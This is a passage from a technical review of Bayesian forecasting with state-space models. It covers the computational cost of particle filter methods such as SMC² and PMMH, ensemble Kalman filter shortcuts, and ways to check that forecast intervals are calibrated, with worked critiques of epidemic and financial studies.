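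These tail probabilities vary widely with σ. Over the posterior, the standard deviation of the probability beyond 169 cases is 0.8 times its mean, while for the probability beyond 242 it is 2.3 times the mean. The highest tenth of the σ draws supply just over a quarter of the first probability but more than 60% of the second. With 100 draws, the 99.9% point therefore depends largely on about ten of them.

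Even with perfect filters, estimating a tail probability with a standard error of 5% of its value takes about 250 independent draws at 169 cases and 2,100 at 242. The next table gives the standard error, as a percentage of the probability, for four ways of dividing a budget of 100,000 moves, with one observation simulated from each particle.

| Draws × particles | 169 or more cases | 242 or more cases |
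| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 × 10,000 | 25% | 74% |
| 100 × 1,000 | 8% | 25% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 3% | 12% |
| 10,000 × 10 | 2% | 10% |

With 100 draws of 1,000 particles, these errors move the 97.5% point by about two cases and the 99.9% point by about six. That is accurate enough for a 95% interval but rather poor for an estimate of extreme risk. The example has no filter bias because it treats the current reproduction number as known. A real filter with ten particles would be badly biased, so the last row is not a recommendation. But increasing the draws from 100 to 1,000 would usually be a better use of the computing budget than keeping 1,000 particles in each filter.

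### Brown's timings on a laptop

In 2022, Brown timed several methods on the returns of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from January 2010 to July 2022. The methods used a four-parameter stochastic volatility model and ran in C++ on an ordinary laptop. Each filter went through all 3,164 observations once.

| Method | Particles | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug-in filter | 100 | 0.56 s |
| 100 filters on 8 cores | 100 in each, 10,000 in all | 2.4–2.9 s |
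| Liu–West, original form | 500 | 8.5–9.9 s |
| Liu–West, simplified form | 500 | 4.6 s |
| PMMH, 100,000 iterations on 251 observations | 7 filters of 100 per iteration | 1.1 hours |

The raw times are misleading because the particle counts differ. The 100 filters moved 100 times as many particles as the plug-in filter but took only four to five times as long. Eight cores can speed up the work by a factor of eight at most, so much of the plug-in filter's 0.56 seconds was probably fixed overhead, such as starting the program and reading the data.

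The Liu–West filter, which gives each particle its own moving θ, was slower than the 100 filters although it had a twentieth as many particles. It ran on one core, and at every date it also computes the covariance of the parameter values and draws new ones. The simplified form omits the first of its two resampling steps, which cut the time by about half. Differences of half a second are probably noise. The 100 filters were faster when they read posterior draws from a file, which counts against Brown's suggestion that reading the file explains the gap between the two runs of each method.

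Running the 100 filters took less than a millisecond per forecast, so with daily data the time needed to average over stored draws is negligible. Generating the draws took nearly all the computing time, even though PMMH used only the 251 returns from 2010. Its 100,000 iterations made about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ particle moves, at 4.4 million per second. At that speed, the refit in the first table would take 38 minutes.

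By the same figures, refitting by PMMH every day is impractical. With the same settings, the run time would grow in proportion to the length of the series, reaching about 14 hours at 3,164 observations. Refitting at every date after the training year would take about two and a half years. Refitting every 21 trading days, roughly once a month, would take about six weeks, which is feasible for a retrospective study on a larger machine. These estimates leave out the time for the extra particles that the longer series would need.

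### Parallel filters

Filters at different values of θ can run on separate processors between resampling steps. Rosato, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements…*, used a parallel version of SMC². In theory, its running time grows only as log₂ N, where N is the number of parameter draws, if the number of processors grows with N. They used 1,024 draws on 32 cores, so each core had to process 32 filters in turn.

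Their version also processes a fixed dataset rather than one observation at a time, so it replaces a PMMH refit, not a daily update that needs little compute. Running 50 iterations with 1,024 draws, 1,024 particles per draw and 730 days of data takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ moves. Parallel computing shortens the run time but does not reduce the number of moves.

PMMH is harder to run in parallel because each iteration starts from the result of the previous one. Brown's program instead ran seven filters at once for every proposed θ and averaged their likelihood estimates, which keeps the likelihood estimate unbiased. This works well if each filter is already fairly accurate. If the log-likelihood from 100 particles has a standard deviation of 0.5, seven such filters are nearly as good as one filter with 700 particles. If the standard deviation is 2, a few very high estimates dominate the average, and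 its relative variance is about ten times that of the single large filter, assuming normal errors in the log-likelihood.

### Better proposals

A better proposal for θ reduces the number of iterations needed, and the easiest way to improve it is to match it to the shape of the posterior. A standard rule for a random walk in d dimensions multiplies the posterior covariance matrix by 2.38²/d. Brown used 2.38²/4 times the identity matrix, which doesn't account for the data determining some parameters much better than others. This may be one reason Brown ran as many as 100,000 iterations.

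More elaborate proposals use the slope of the log posterior, and sometimes its curvature, to move towards values of θ with higher posterior density. In *Hess-MC²*, Murphy, Rosato and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds in SMC² with 32 parameter draws and 500 particles, averaging over 50 simulated data sets. They tried 20 step sizes for each proposal and reported the result at the median one.

| Model | Proposal | Reported error | Run time relative to random walk |
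| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, normal noise | Random walk | 0.0569 | 1 |
| | Slope | 0.0019 | 2.45 |
| | Slope and curvature | 0.0015 | 12.2 |
| Epidemic | Random walk | 0.0039 | 1 |
| | Slope | 0.0020 | 1.52 |
| | Slope and curvature | 0.0012 | 5.26 |

Every run with the new proposals took longer than with a random walk. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much more accurate a random walk would be if it ran as long. The paper labels its errors as root mean squared errors, but they are too small for that, because in the linear model the slope proposal's average estimate of one parameter was off by 0.06, about thirty times the reported error. They are probably mean squared errors. If so, they can be compared directly with run time, because Monte Carlo variance is inversely proportional to it.

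On that reading, the slope was clearly worth using in the linear model, where it cut the error by a factor of 29 and took 2.45 times as long to run. In the epidemic model, it roughly halved the error and took about one and a half times as long, a small net gain. Adding the curvature there cut the error by a factor of 3.4 but took 5.3 times as long, so a longer random walk might have done as well. A random walk with the best of its 20 step sizes beat the best slope proposal in the epidemic model. The main advantage of the new proposals was that they were less sensitive to the step size, which saves the forecaster some trial runs.

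### Ensemble Kalman filters inside SMC²

Two groups independently reduced the cost of SMC² by replacing its inner particle filters with ensemble Kalman filters: Golightly and colleagues, and Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation*. An ensemble Kalman filter also simulates a set of possible states, called members, but it shifts them towards the new observation instead of weighting and resampling them:

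x_i,new = x_i + K (y_t − ỹ_i), where K = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

Here ỹ_i is an observation simulated from member i, and the filter estimates K from the members. It takes the density of y_t from a normal distribution whose mean and variance it computes from the members. Because every member keeps its weight, a small ensemble can handle precise or high-dimensional observations on which a particle filter of the same size would fail.

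The method approximates the predicted states and observations as jointly normal. Adding ensemble members does not remove the resulting error, so the method targets a posterior slightly different from the exact one however much computing the forecaster uses. Temfack and Wyse adapted the filter to case counts by letting the observation variance depend on the predicted number of cases. They also used a normal density formula that corrects for the ensemble's limited size. They warn that the filter can overstate uncertainty when counts are very low.

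| Study and model | Ensemble version | SMC² with particle filters | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golightly: predator and prey | 129 s | 561 s | 4.3 |
| Golightly: Lorenz 96, 5 dimensions | 14 min | 56 min | 4.0 |
| Golightly: Lorenz 96, 10 dimensions | 147 min | 2,737 min | 19 |
| Temfack and Wyse: three simulated epidemics | 467–639 s | 2,277–3,929 s | 4.9, 6.1 and 6.9 |
| Temfack and Wyse: US mpox cases, 2022 | 16 min | nearly 2.5 hours | about 9 |

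Lorenz 96 is a standard test model from atmospheric science. Golightly and colleagues report a speed-up of 3.5 for its five-dimensional version, but this is the ratio of the final particle counts, 450 to 128. The speed-up calculated from the run times is 4.0. The factor of 19 comes from a single run of each method, with 249 ensemble members and 4,762 particles. It probably reflects a real pattern, since particle filters need many more particles as the number of observed quantities grows.

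Temfack and Wyse used 200 members or particles in both versions, so their speed-up must come from updates that need less computation or from fewer rejuvenations. It may also depend partly on how they wrote the two programs.

The loss of accuracy was small in these tests. In the predator–prey model, the ensemble version's posterior means for two of the three parameters were about 1% and 2% too low. Golightly and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the ensemble filter guides a particle filter, whose weights partly correct the approximation. This method removed about half of the 2% error and took 287 seconds, roughly half as long as ordinary SMC².

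The approximation can also fail completely, as it does in the basic stochastic volatility model. The expected return in that model is zero whatever the volatility, so the covariance between the state and the observation is zero and so is K, apart from sampling noise. The filter therefore cannot use the returns to update its estimate of volatility. Taking the logarithm of the squared return makes the observation linear in the state, but the noise is then far from normal. The ensemble speed-ups for epidemics therefore do not carry over directly to financial returns.

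### A faster sampler for macroeconomic models

In a vector autoregression, the standard forecasting model in macroeconomics, each series depends on past values of itself and of all the others. The 2026 paper by Chopin and colleagues combines such a model with shocks whose variances change over time. With 15 monthly US series and nine lags, the model has 2,040 regression coefficients, 105 parameters linking the shocks of different series and 15 variances for the volatility shocks. PMMH is impractical at this size because a random walk in over 2,000 dimensions has to take tiny steps, and a filter for 15 volatilities at once needs very many particles.

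Their sampler updates the parameters and the volatility paths in turn. It transforms the data so that, given the parameters, the volatility of each series has its own state-space model. It can update the 15 volatility paths one by one or in parallel, each with a small particle filter that keeps the current path as one of its particles and draws a new path from the result. This step leaves the exact posterior unchanged with as few as two particles, whereas the usual method approximates the noise in the log squared shocks by a mixture of normal distributions.

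The transformation also weakens the dependence between the equations' coefficients. In the previous best sampler, by Carriero and colleagues, the likelihood links the coefficients of different equations, and this dependence does not weaken as data accumulate. In the new sampler, only the prior links them, and their partial correlations shrink at rate 1/T. One pass through all the parameters takes about the same amount of computation in both samplers, but successive draws from the new one are less correlated. In the application with 15 series, the new sampler's effective sample size per second was about 14 times as large for the regression coefficients and 3.4 times as large for the volatilities.

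These gains apply to sampling from the posterior at one date. For forecasts at every date, Chopin and colleagues use the sampler as the rejuvenation step of SMC², in a smaller model with six series. They also reduce the computation by resampling only some of the parameter draws, running a short chain from each, and keeping every value along the chains. Ordinary SMC² would keep only the last value of each chain.

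The faster sampler should reduce the number of passes needed at each rejuvenation, but every pass still goes through all the data up to time t, so rejuvenation takes longer as t grows. With monthly data this growth is slow. Adding ten years of data to an initial 30 would make each pass take about a third longer.

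## How to check that the intervals are calibrated

Forecast intervals are calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as stated, so 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes and 50% intervals about 50%. Checking this requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. It is easy to invalidate the comparison by letting a forecast use data from after the forecast date, and detecting small errors in coverage takes thousands of forecasts.

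### One date at a time

Dawid (1984) proposed judging a forecasting system only by the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes that followed. This is the prequential principle, from "predictive" and "sequential", and it leads to a simple routine for state-space models.

1. At forecast origin t, compute the posterior of θ and the filtered state from the data up to t alone.
2. Compute the forecast of y_{t+1} and store it.
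3. When y_{t+1} arrives, record which intervals contained it, the forecast's cumulative probability at that value, and the forecast's scores.
4. Move the origin to t + 1 and repeat.

Step 1 should use the figures that were available at the time, because agencies often revise economic series and case counts later. The choice of model and prior should not depend on later data either.

The posterior in step 1 doesn't have to be up to date. Refitting once a month and using old parameter draws in between may make the forecasts worse, but they still use no future data. The check then measures the system as it would run in practice.

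SMC² produces the forecasts for this routine as it runs. *Efficient real-time monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic* (2016) describes this as an advantage of sequential Monte Carlo in a pandemic, because formal checks of the one-step forecasts can reveal an inadequate model in time to change it. For models fitted by ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo, Buerkner (2020) reweights old posterior draws and refits only when the weights become too uneven. The website of Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, has a practical guide to this method.

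The record of forecasts is useful even if the model is wrong. There is then no true θ, but some value of θ still gives the best one-step forecasts on average. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) takes this value as the target, following Skouras and Dawid (2000), and shows that the θ minimising the accumulated one-step loss approaches it as the series grows.

### Parameters fitted to the whole series

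The most common way to leak future data into the check is to estimate θ once from the whole series and then run the filter through the same data. The estimate of θ then already reflects the outcomes being forecast, although the procedure looks sequential because each forecast uses a state based only on the past.

For ten independent normal observations with a known variance, plug-in 95% intervals around the sample mean contain 93.8% of new observations, as calculated earlier, but 96.1% of the ten observations used to compute the mean. Checking the intervals against those ten observations therefore makes coverage look too high when it is actually too low. The effect on coverage is small in a long series with well-estimated parameters.

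The effect on a comparison of log scores is worse. The sum of the one-step log densities at a fixed θ is the log-likelihood of the series, and *Other methods*, an online supplement to a study of reproduction-number estimates, points out that the maximum-likelihood value is therefore the one that optimises the one-step forecasts. Let θ̂ be this value for the whole series, and L(θ) the likelihood. The integrated forecasts, computed properly from a prior p(θ), have a total log score of

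log ∫ L(θ) p(θ) dθ ≤ log L(θ̂)

because an average can't exceed the maximum. The plug-in forecast with hindsight therefore scores at least as well as the integrated forecast on every possible series, so its victory says nothing about which method forecasts better.

### Smoothed predictions

The second leak of future data is through smoothed states. The smoothed state at date t depends on y_t and all later observations, so simulating an observation from it and comparing the result with y_t does not test a one-step forecast. This mistake is easy to make when a program stores smoothed states.

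Intervals simulated from the smoothed state are too wide for the observations used to estimate it, even if the model is right and θ is known. In a random walk plus noise model, let the observation noise have variance 1 and the random walk's steps have variance q. In the middle of a long series, the smoothed state then has variance V = q/√(q² + 4q). A simulated observation has variance 1 + V around the smoothed mean, but the actual observation has a variance of only 1 − V around it, because it was used to estimate that mean. The 95% intervals therefore contain 97.8% of the observations if q = 0.1 and 99.8% if q = 1. Estimating the state from data only up to and including y_t raises the coverage for q = 0.1 further, to 99.0%, because y_t then has more influence on the estimate.

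In the code for a bootstrap filter, the position of one line can determine whether simulated observations are one-step forecasts. *The bootstrap filter*, a chapter on the epidemic primer's companion website, gives an example that projects the particles using data up to t − 1, weights them by the count on day t, and then resamples their last 40 days together. Observations simulated right after the projection are one-step forecasts, but those simulated after the resampling are not, because the particles have already been weighted by the count on day t. If the observations are simulated after the resampling, those for earlier days also change as new data arrive.

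*Other methods* explains that a score computed from smoothed predictions measures how well the model describes the process behind the data, rather than how well it predicts future data. Such a score can help in choosing a model for past infections, but it doesn't test forecast intervals.

### The primer's coverage figures

Steyn and colleagues report that the 95% intervals from their simplest model of New Zealand's first COVID-19 wave contained 97.9% of all daily case counts and 95.4% of the non-zero ones. The first leak certainly affects these figures, because PMMH estimated σ from the whole wave. The code in *Introductory models*, for a nearly identical model, also fits σ to all 100 days and then resamples the states up to 50 days back.

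It is less clear whether the second leak also affects the primer's coverage figures. The primer explains how to compute both one-step and smoothed predictions, but doesn't state which the coverage figures describe. It defines its other two measures, the root mean squared error and the CRPS, for predictions given all the data, and it calls the corresponding checks of a later model "within-sample". This suggests that the coverage figures also describe smoothed predictions.

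At least for the simplest model, though, coverage of 95.4% on non-zero days looks more like that of one-step predictions than of smoothed intervals. If we treat the Poisson noise as roughly normal on the log scale and set σ to 0.24, the formula for V implies that smoothed 95% intervals should contain about 99.5% of counts when the expected number of cases is 10, and practically all of them when it is 100. The 95.4% is also inconsistent with the 97.9%, because with no more than 100 days, 97.9% allows at most two misses, but 95.4% needs at least three (for example, 62 of 65 days covered). At least one figure probably contains an error or comes from a different run.

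For the model with hidden infections, 100% of the counts fell inside the 95% intervals, often close to the predicted means. Steyn and colleagues conclude that the model allows too much observation noise, possibly because of the prior on the reporting parameter. They may be right, but smoothed predictions would give the same result even if the model had no fault.

Leaving out the days with zero cases also biases the measured coverage, because it selects days by their outcome. Suppose the forecast is Poisson with a mean of 0.02 and is exactly right. Its 95% interval contains only zero, so it covers 98% of all days and none of the non-zero ones. Selecting days by something known in advance, such as a forecast mean above 5, avoids this bias.

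None of these figures can therefore show that the one-step intervals are calibrated. Steyn and Parag (2025), in *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, come much closer to the prequential routine. They study two simpler models, each with one parameter that controls how smoothly the reproduction number changes, and compute that parameter's posterior at each date from the cases up to that date. Their check on New Zealand data from 2021 has a different limitation, because they first replaced the daily counts with a five-day moving average. If each average covers the latest five days, the forecaster already knows four of the five counts when predicting the next average. Coverage for the averaged series is therefore weak evidence of coverage for the daily counts.

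### The probability integral transform

Coverage at one level ignores most of the forecast distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses all of it. Let F_t be the distribution function of the forecast issued at date t. The PIT is

u_{t+1} = F_t(y_{t+1})

If the outcome is continuous and drawn from F_t, the PIT u_{t+1} is uniform between 0 and 1. A histogram of many PITs should then be flat, and if it isn't, its shape shows what is wrong with the forecasts. The table gives the share of PITs in some of the ten equal bins for normal forecasts with different faults.

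| Fault | Lowest bin | Average of the middle two | Highest bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| True standard deviation 20% larger than forecast | 14.3% | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| True standard deviation 20% smaller than forecast | 5.5% | 12.4% | 5.5% |
| Forecast mean too low by half a standard deviation | 3.7% | 8.8% | 21.7% |

The histogram is U-shaped when forecasts are too narrow, hump-shaped when they are too wide, and sloped when their mean is biased. The plug-in forecast from ten normal observations with unknown mean and variance gives a mild U, with 12.6% of outcomes in each outer bin instead of 10%. That difference would not be visible with 100 forecasts, because even a calibrated forecast would put 10 outcomes in each bin, give or take 3.

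To compute the PIT of an integrated forecast, average the cumulative probability over all the propagated particles:

u_{t+1} = (1/(N_θ N_x)) Σ_j Σ_i F(y_{t+1} | x_{t+1}^{ij}, θ_j)

Here F(y | x, θ) is the distribution function of an observation given its state and parameters. If the forecaster only has simulated observations, the share of the pool at or below the outcome also estimates the PIT, but with more noise. With SMC², the average uses the weights from before the update. Each date should contribute one PIT to the histogram. Plotting a separate PIT for each of the N_θ draws would test the known-θ forecasts instead of their mixture.

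For counts, the distribution function jumps, and F_t(y_{t+1}) is not uniform even if the forecast is perfect. The usual remedy is to spread each outcome over its jump at random:

u_{t+1} = F_t(y_{t+1} − 1) + v [ F_t(y_{t+1}) − F_t(y_{t+1} − 1) ]

where v is a fresh uniform random number. This makes the PIT exactly uniform under a correct forecast. For example, if the forecast is Poisson with mean 1 and no cases occur, u is uniform between 0 and 0.37. With mean 0.02, it is uniform between 0 and 0.98, so a day with no cases at the end of an epidemic provides almost no information about calibration. To avoid the extra randomness, one can spread each outcome evenly over the bins its jump covers, which gives the histogram that random draws would give on average.

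### Rosenblatt's result

Rosenblatt showed in 1952 that if you transform each variable in a series of continuous random variables by its distribution function given the earlier ones, the results are uniform and independent. For forecasts, this holds because a correct forecast makes the PIT u_{t+1} uniform whatever the past y_{1:t} was, so u_{t+1} is independent of that past and therefore of all the earlier PITs.

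If θ is drawn from the prior and the data are then generated by the model with that θ, the integrated forecast is the conditional distribution of each observation given the earlier ones. Its probability integral transforms (PITs) are therefore exactly independent and uniform from the first observation, however little the data reveal about θ. Plug-in forecasts do not have this property.

Simulated data provide a strict test of a forecasting program before it is used on real data. In each repetition, you draw θ from the prior, simulate a series using that θ, run the whole program on the series and store the probability integral transforms (PITs). After a few hundred repetitions, any clear departure from independent uniform values must come from a programming error or Monte Carlo error.

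A real series has only one θ, and for a fixed θ the result is only approximate. Suppose that the observations are independent and normal with variance 1, and that their mean μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. For a fixed μ, the forecast after n observations is off by μ/(n + 1) on average. The product of the forecast errors after n and after a larger number m of observations has an expected value of

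(μ² − 1) / ((n + 1)(m + 1))

The prior mean of μ² is 1, so the product averages zero over the prior. But if the true μ is 2, the errors tend to have the same sign, because the prior pulls all the forecasts in the same direction. The effect fades quickly in this example, with the average error falling to 0.2 after nine observations and 0.02 after 99. It lasts much longer for parameters about which each observation provides little information, such as the variance of a slowly drifting trend. A poor prior for such a parameter can therefore affect the PITs of a long series even when the rest of the model is right.

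### How many forecasts a coverage check takes

If misses are independent, the observed coverage over T forecasts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/T), where p is the true coverage. For 95% intervals and 100 forecasts, this is 2.2 percentage points. Calibrated 95% intervals would contain from 91 to 99 of the 100 outcomes about 97% of the time.

Telling a true coverage of 94% from 95% takes about 3,900 forecasts, for a test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference):

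T = (1.96 √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 √(0.94 × 0.06))² / 0.01²

That is over 15 years of daily returns or 325 years of monthly data. The series Brown used, with 3,164 returns, would be too short.

Larger errors are easier to find, and the best level to check depends on the kind of error. In the next table, each plug-in forecast is based on a separate set of ten normal observations with unknown mean and variance.

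| Stated level | Actual coverage | Forecasts for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 46.4% | 1,500 |
| 80% | 74.7% | 470 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 230 |
| 99% | 96.4% | about 180 |

Parameter uncertainty mainly affects the tails, so the 50% interval is a poor check for it. A wrong mean or a wrong reaction to recent data may be clearer in the centre. It is therefore best to report coverage at several levels and to count misses above and below each interval separately, because the two counts can differ widely even when their total looks right.

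The primer's other checks use small samples, so they give only limited evidence about calibration. The 95% intervals from its weekly model of the 2024 data covered all 14 observations, which correct intervals would do 49% of the time. In all three 2024 models, every outcome during a four-week projection also fell inside the 95% intervals, and Steyn and colleagues take this as a sign that the models overstate uncertainty. But correct intervals would cover all of 28 independent days 24% of the time. Perfect coverage is even more likely here because the projections all start from one date, so their errors tend to move together.

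### Independence

Misses can occur at the right overall rate but cluster in time. An interval of constant width might contain 95% of share returns over ten years, with nearly all the misses in a few turbulent months. The standard error above would then also be too small.

A simple test for clustering compares the miss rate immediately after a miss with the overall miss rate. It needs a long series because, if misses are independent and occur 5% of the time, 100 forecasts should contain only about 0.25 pairs of consecutive misses on average. In 1,000 forecasts, the expected number is about 2.5, and eight or more would be strong evidence of clustering.

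Tests of the probability integral transforms (PITs) use more of the data than a check of interval coverage does. If u is the PIT of each observation, correlation between successive values of u − ½ suggests that the forecast mean is updated incorrectly after new observations, and correlation between successive values of (u − ½)² suggests the same of the forecast variance. If the PITs are independent, each correlation has a standard error of about 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts.

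The random walk plus noise model provides an example of what these tests can detect. Suppose that q = 1, so the estimated state should move by 0.62 of each forecast error, but the forecaster moves it by 0.27, the correct fraction for q = 0.1. If the forecaster also sets the interval width from the typical size of past errors, the 95% intervals still contain 95% of outcomes and the PIT histogram is flat. But successive errors have a correlation of 0.43, which is more than four standard errors from zero with only 100 forecasts.

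### Why interval width matters too

Even independent, uniform PITs do not guarantee good forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give an example in which every forecast is wrong. The outcome is always standard normal, but each day the forecaster tosses a coin and issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, centred either on 0 and 1 or on 0 and −1.

To see why the PITs are uniform, let x be the point where the first mixture's cumulative probability is u, so that ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1) = u. The second mixture reaches u at x − 1. The outcome falls below these two points with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), which average to u, so the PIT is below u with probability u. The PITs are also independent, because the tosses and the outcomes are. Yet the forecast standard deviation is 12% too large, and the forecaster could improve every forecast by ignoring the coin.

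Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is, subject to calibration. Steyn and Parag adopt the same aim and ask how much miscoverage one should accept in return for narrower intervals. A calibration report should therefore include the average interval width at each level. Comparing widths makes sense only between forecasts with similar calibration, because the narrower intervals of a plug-in forecast are no advantage if they contain too few outcomes.

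### Computing the log score and the CRPS

A scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together. The log score of an integrated forecast is the logarithm of the outcome's density, averaged over all the draws and particles. This average is unbiased if the draws come from the right distribution, but its logarithm is too low on average, by about half the relative variance of the average. For independent draws of d well-estimated parameters, the bias from using a finite number of draws is roughly

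−d / (2 n N_θ)

where n is the number of observations behind the posterior. In the normal example with two unknown parameters and n = 100, the bias is −0.0001 with 100 draws and −0.001 with ten. The true advantage of the integrated forecast was only 0.0003, so with ten draws it would appear to lose to the plug-in forecast. Noise from the state particles lowers the score further.

The CRPS is the integrated squared gap between the forecast distribution function and the outcome's step function. It also equals

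E|Y − y_{t+1}| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from the forecast. With a pool of M = N_θ N_x simulated observations, the usual estimate is

(1/M) Σ_k |Y_k − y_{t+1}| − (1/(2M²)) Σ_k Σ_l |Y_k − Y_l|

Sorting the pool makes this fast even for 100,000 draws, because the second term can then be computed as the single sum (1/M²) Σ_k (2k − M − 1) Y_(k), where Y_(k) is the k-th smallest draw. The primer gives this estimate correctly, but the line just before it has the signs reversed, which would give better forecasts higher scores instead of lower ones.

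This estimate is slightly too high, which again makes the forecast look worse than it is. The double sum compares each draw with itself, and it compares too many pairs that share a θ. Let D_diff be the average absolute difference between two observations simulated from independent draws of θ, and D_same the average difference between two simulated from the same θ. The bias is then

(D_diff − D_same)/(2N_θ) + D_same/(2N_θ N_x)

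Using only pairs from different draws of θ in the second term removes the bias, though the bias is usually too small to matter. In the epidemic example worked by hand, with 100 draws and 1,000 particles per draw, the bias is less than 0.01 cases, compared with an average CRPS of about 16.

Averaging the CRPS of the separate draws causes a larger error. On average, the result exceeds the CRPS of the pooled forecast by ½(D_diff − D_same), however many draws one uses. *Other methods* makes this mistake for one version of EpiLPS, a program for estimating reproduction numbers, but pools the samples for another version that averages over its parameters. The second version scored better, and *Other methods* cites this in favour of averaging over parameters, but some of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

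*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) proves that the CRPS of the pooled forecast distribution converges to the right value as the number of draws grows, under the weak condition that the outcome has a finite mean. The proof for the log score needs much stricter conditions, although the paper suggests that weaker ones are probably enough. The log score depends on the forecast density at the observed outcome, which may lie far out in a tail with few draws. A forecaster who has only simulated observations must also estimate that density by smoothing them, which adds another source of error.

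### Paired differences

Outcomes vary far more than the quality of two similar forecasts does, so comparing their average scores on different data is almost hopeless. Scoring both forecasts on the same outcomes removes most of this noise. The quantity to test is the mean of

d_t = S_t(integrated) − S_t(plug-in)

where S_t is either score at date t. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d_t divided by √T if the differences are independent, and it needs a correction for autocorrelation if they are not.

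If a plug-in forecast's variance is 5.5% too small, close to the earlier example with 40 observations, and the integrated forecast is correct, the integrated forecast's log score is higher by 0.0008 per date on average. A single log score has a standard deviation of over 0.7, but the difference between the two forecasts' scores on the same date has a standard deviation of only 0.04. Detecting the gain with 80% power therefore takes about 20,000 paired forecasts, compared with some 12 million for each method if the methods were scored on different outcomes.

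A coverage test would find the same fault with about 8,500 forecasts, so paired scores are not more sensitive to every fault. If the only error is that the interval is slightly too narrow, the score difference shrinks with the square of the error, while the coverage gap shrinks in proportion to the error.

Paired scores work better than coverage tests when the forecasts differ in their centres or in how they respond to new observations. In the example where the forecaster updates the state by 0.27 of each error instead of 0.62, a coverage test would miss the fault because the intervals still contain 95% of outcomes. The correct forecast gains 0.115 in log score per date, and about 230 paired forecasts would be enough to detect this gain, even after allowing for autocorrelation in the score differences. Integrated and plug-in forecasts can also differ in this way, especially just after a surprising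 observation.

The choice of score affects which dates count most. The log score has the same scale at every level of the series, but one outcome in the far tail can change it sharply. The CRPS is in the units of the data, so the weeks around an epidemic's peak may determine the result of the comparison, but a single extreme outcome has less influence. Both are safer than the error of the forecast mean. For the 2024 data, the primer compares a model that ignores the day of the week with one that includes it. On four-week projections, the simpler model's CRPS was 1.53 times as large, but its root mean squared error was 255 times as large, probably because a few simulated epidemics that grew explosively dominated its mean.

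## Studies comparing forecasts with and without parameter uncertainty

To isolate the effect of averaging over θ, a study would fit one model to one data set and make both a plug-in and an integrated forecast at every date, changing nothing else. Most of the studies below also change something else or address a related question.

| Study | What it compares | Does the baseline plug in an estimate of θ? |
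| --- | --- | --- |
| Steyn and Parag, main results | Default parameter values and averaging | No, it uses a fixed default |
| Steyn and Parag, supplement | Optimised parameters and averaging | Yes |
| Brown | Posterior mean, averaging, and moving parameters | Yes |
| Leung and colleagues | Four particle filters, all with averaging | No plug-in forecast |
| Temfack and Wyse | An epidemic model with averaging, and an autoregression | No plug-in forecast |

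### Default and averaged smoothing in two epidemic models

EpiEstim and EpiFilter are popular methods for estimating an epidemic's reproduction number R_t from daily case counts. Both treat each day's count as Poisson, with mean R_t times a weighted sum of recent counts. EpiEstim assumes R_t has been constant for the last k days, usually seven. EpiFilter models R_t as a random walk whose daily step has standard deviation η√R_{t−1}, with a default η of 0.1. A large k or a small η gives smooth estimates that react slowly to changes in R_t.

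Steyn and Parag compared the default versions of EpiEstim and EpiFilter with versions that average over the posterior of k or η. Their priors were uniform, from 1 to 30 days for k and from 0 to 1 for η. Neither method needs a particle filter. EpiEstim's one-step forecast is a negative binomial distribution with a known formula, and EpiFilter does its calculations on a grid, so the differences between the forecasts contain no Monte Carlo error.

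They simulated one epidemic from each of three patterns for R_t: a random walk with η = 0.1, a sine wave and a series of sudden steps. These are some of the shares of days on which the 95% interval contained the true R_t:

| Simulation and method | Default | Averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sine wave, EpiEstim | 8.9% | 81.1% |
| Steps, EpiEstim | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Sine wave, EpiFilter | 81.1% | 92.2% |

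All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of days out of 90, so the first row is a rise from 8 days to 73. Neighbouring days share most of their data, so 90 days provide far fewer than 90 independent tests. The improvement for EpiEstim on the sine wave is still much too large to be luck, but the rise from 73 to 83 days for EpiFilter is less certain.

Coverage of the next day's case count also improved in all three simulations for both methods, and more for EpiEstim than for EpiFilter. But a forecaster of cases would gain less than the figures for R_t suggest, because Poisson noise hides many errors in R_t. For example, if the true R_t is 1 and 100 cases are expected tomorrow, EpiEstim with a seven-day window might estimate R_t at 0.90, with a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.97 that misses the true value. Its interval for tomorrow's cases would run from about 70 to 111 and still have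 a probability of roughly 87% of containing the count.

Averaging improved the CRPS of the case forecasts in every simulation except the one with EpiFilter on the series of steps, where the CRPS got slightly worse. Over repeated simulations of that kind, averaging improved EpiFilter's CRPS too.

At least one of the improvements must be luck, though. In the random walk simulation, EpiFilter's default η is the true value, so the default forecast is already essentially right. Averaging over other values of η can't be expected to improve it, yet the averaged forecast had better coverage and CRPS. A single simulated epidemic is evidently not enough to measure small effects.

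### The 2021 outbreak in Auckland

Steyn and Parag also fitted both methods to cases from New Zealand's delta variant outbreak between August and December 2021. Averaging improved the CRPS of both methods and the coverage of EpiEstim.

The posterior distributions suggest that little of this improvement came from averaging over parameter values. For EpiEstim, almost all the posterior probability was on k = 2, so the integrated forecast was practically the same as the plug-in forecast at that value. The improvement therefore came from using two days instead of seven, a change that an ordinary point estimate would also have made.

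A window of k days includes the day being forecast, so with k = 2 the forecast uses only the latest count, and a shorter window would use no data. The data were the five-day moving averages mentioned earlier. Successive averages share most of their counts, which probably explains part of the preference for such a short window. A longer window might well have been preferred for raw daily counts, which are noisier.

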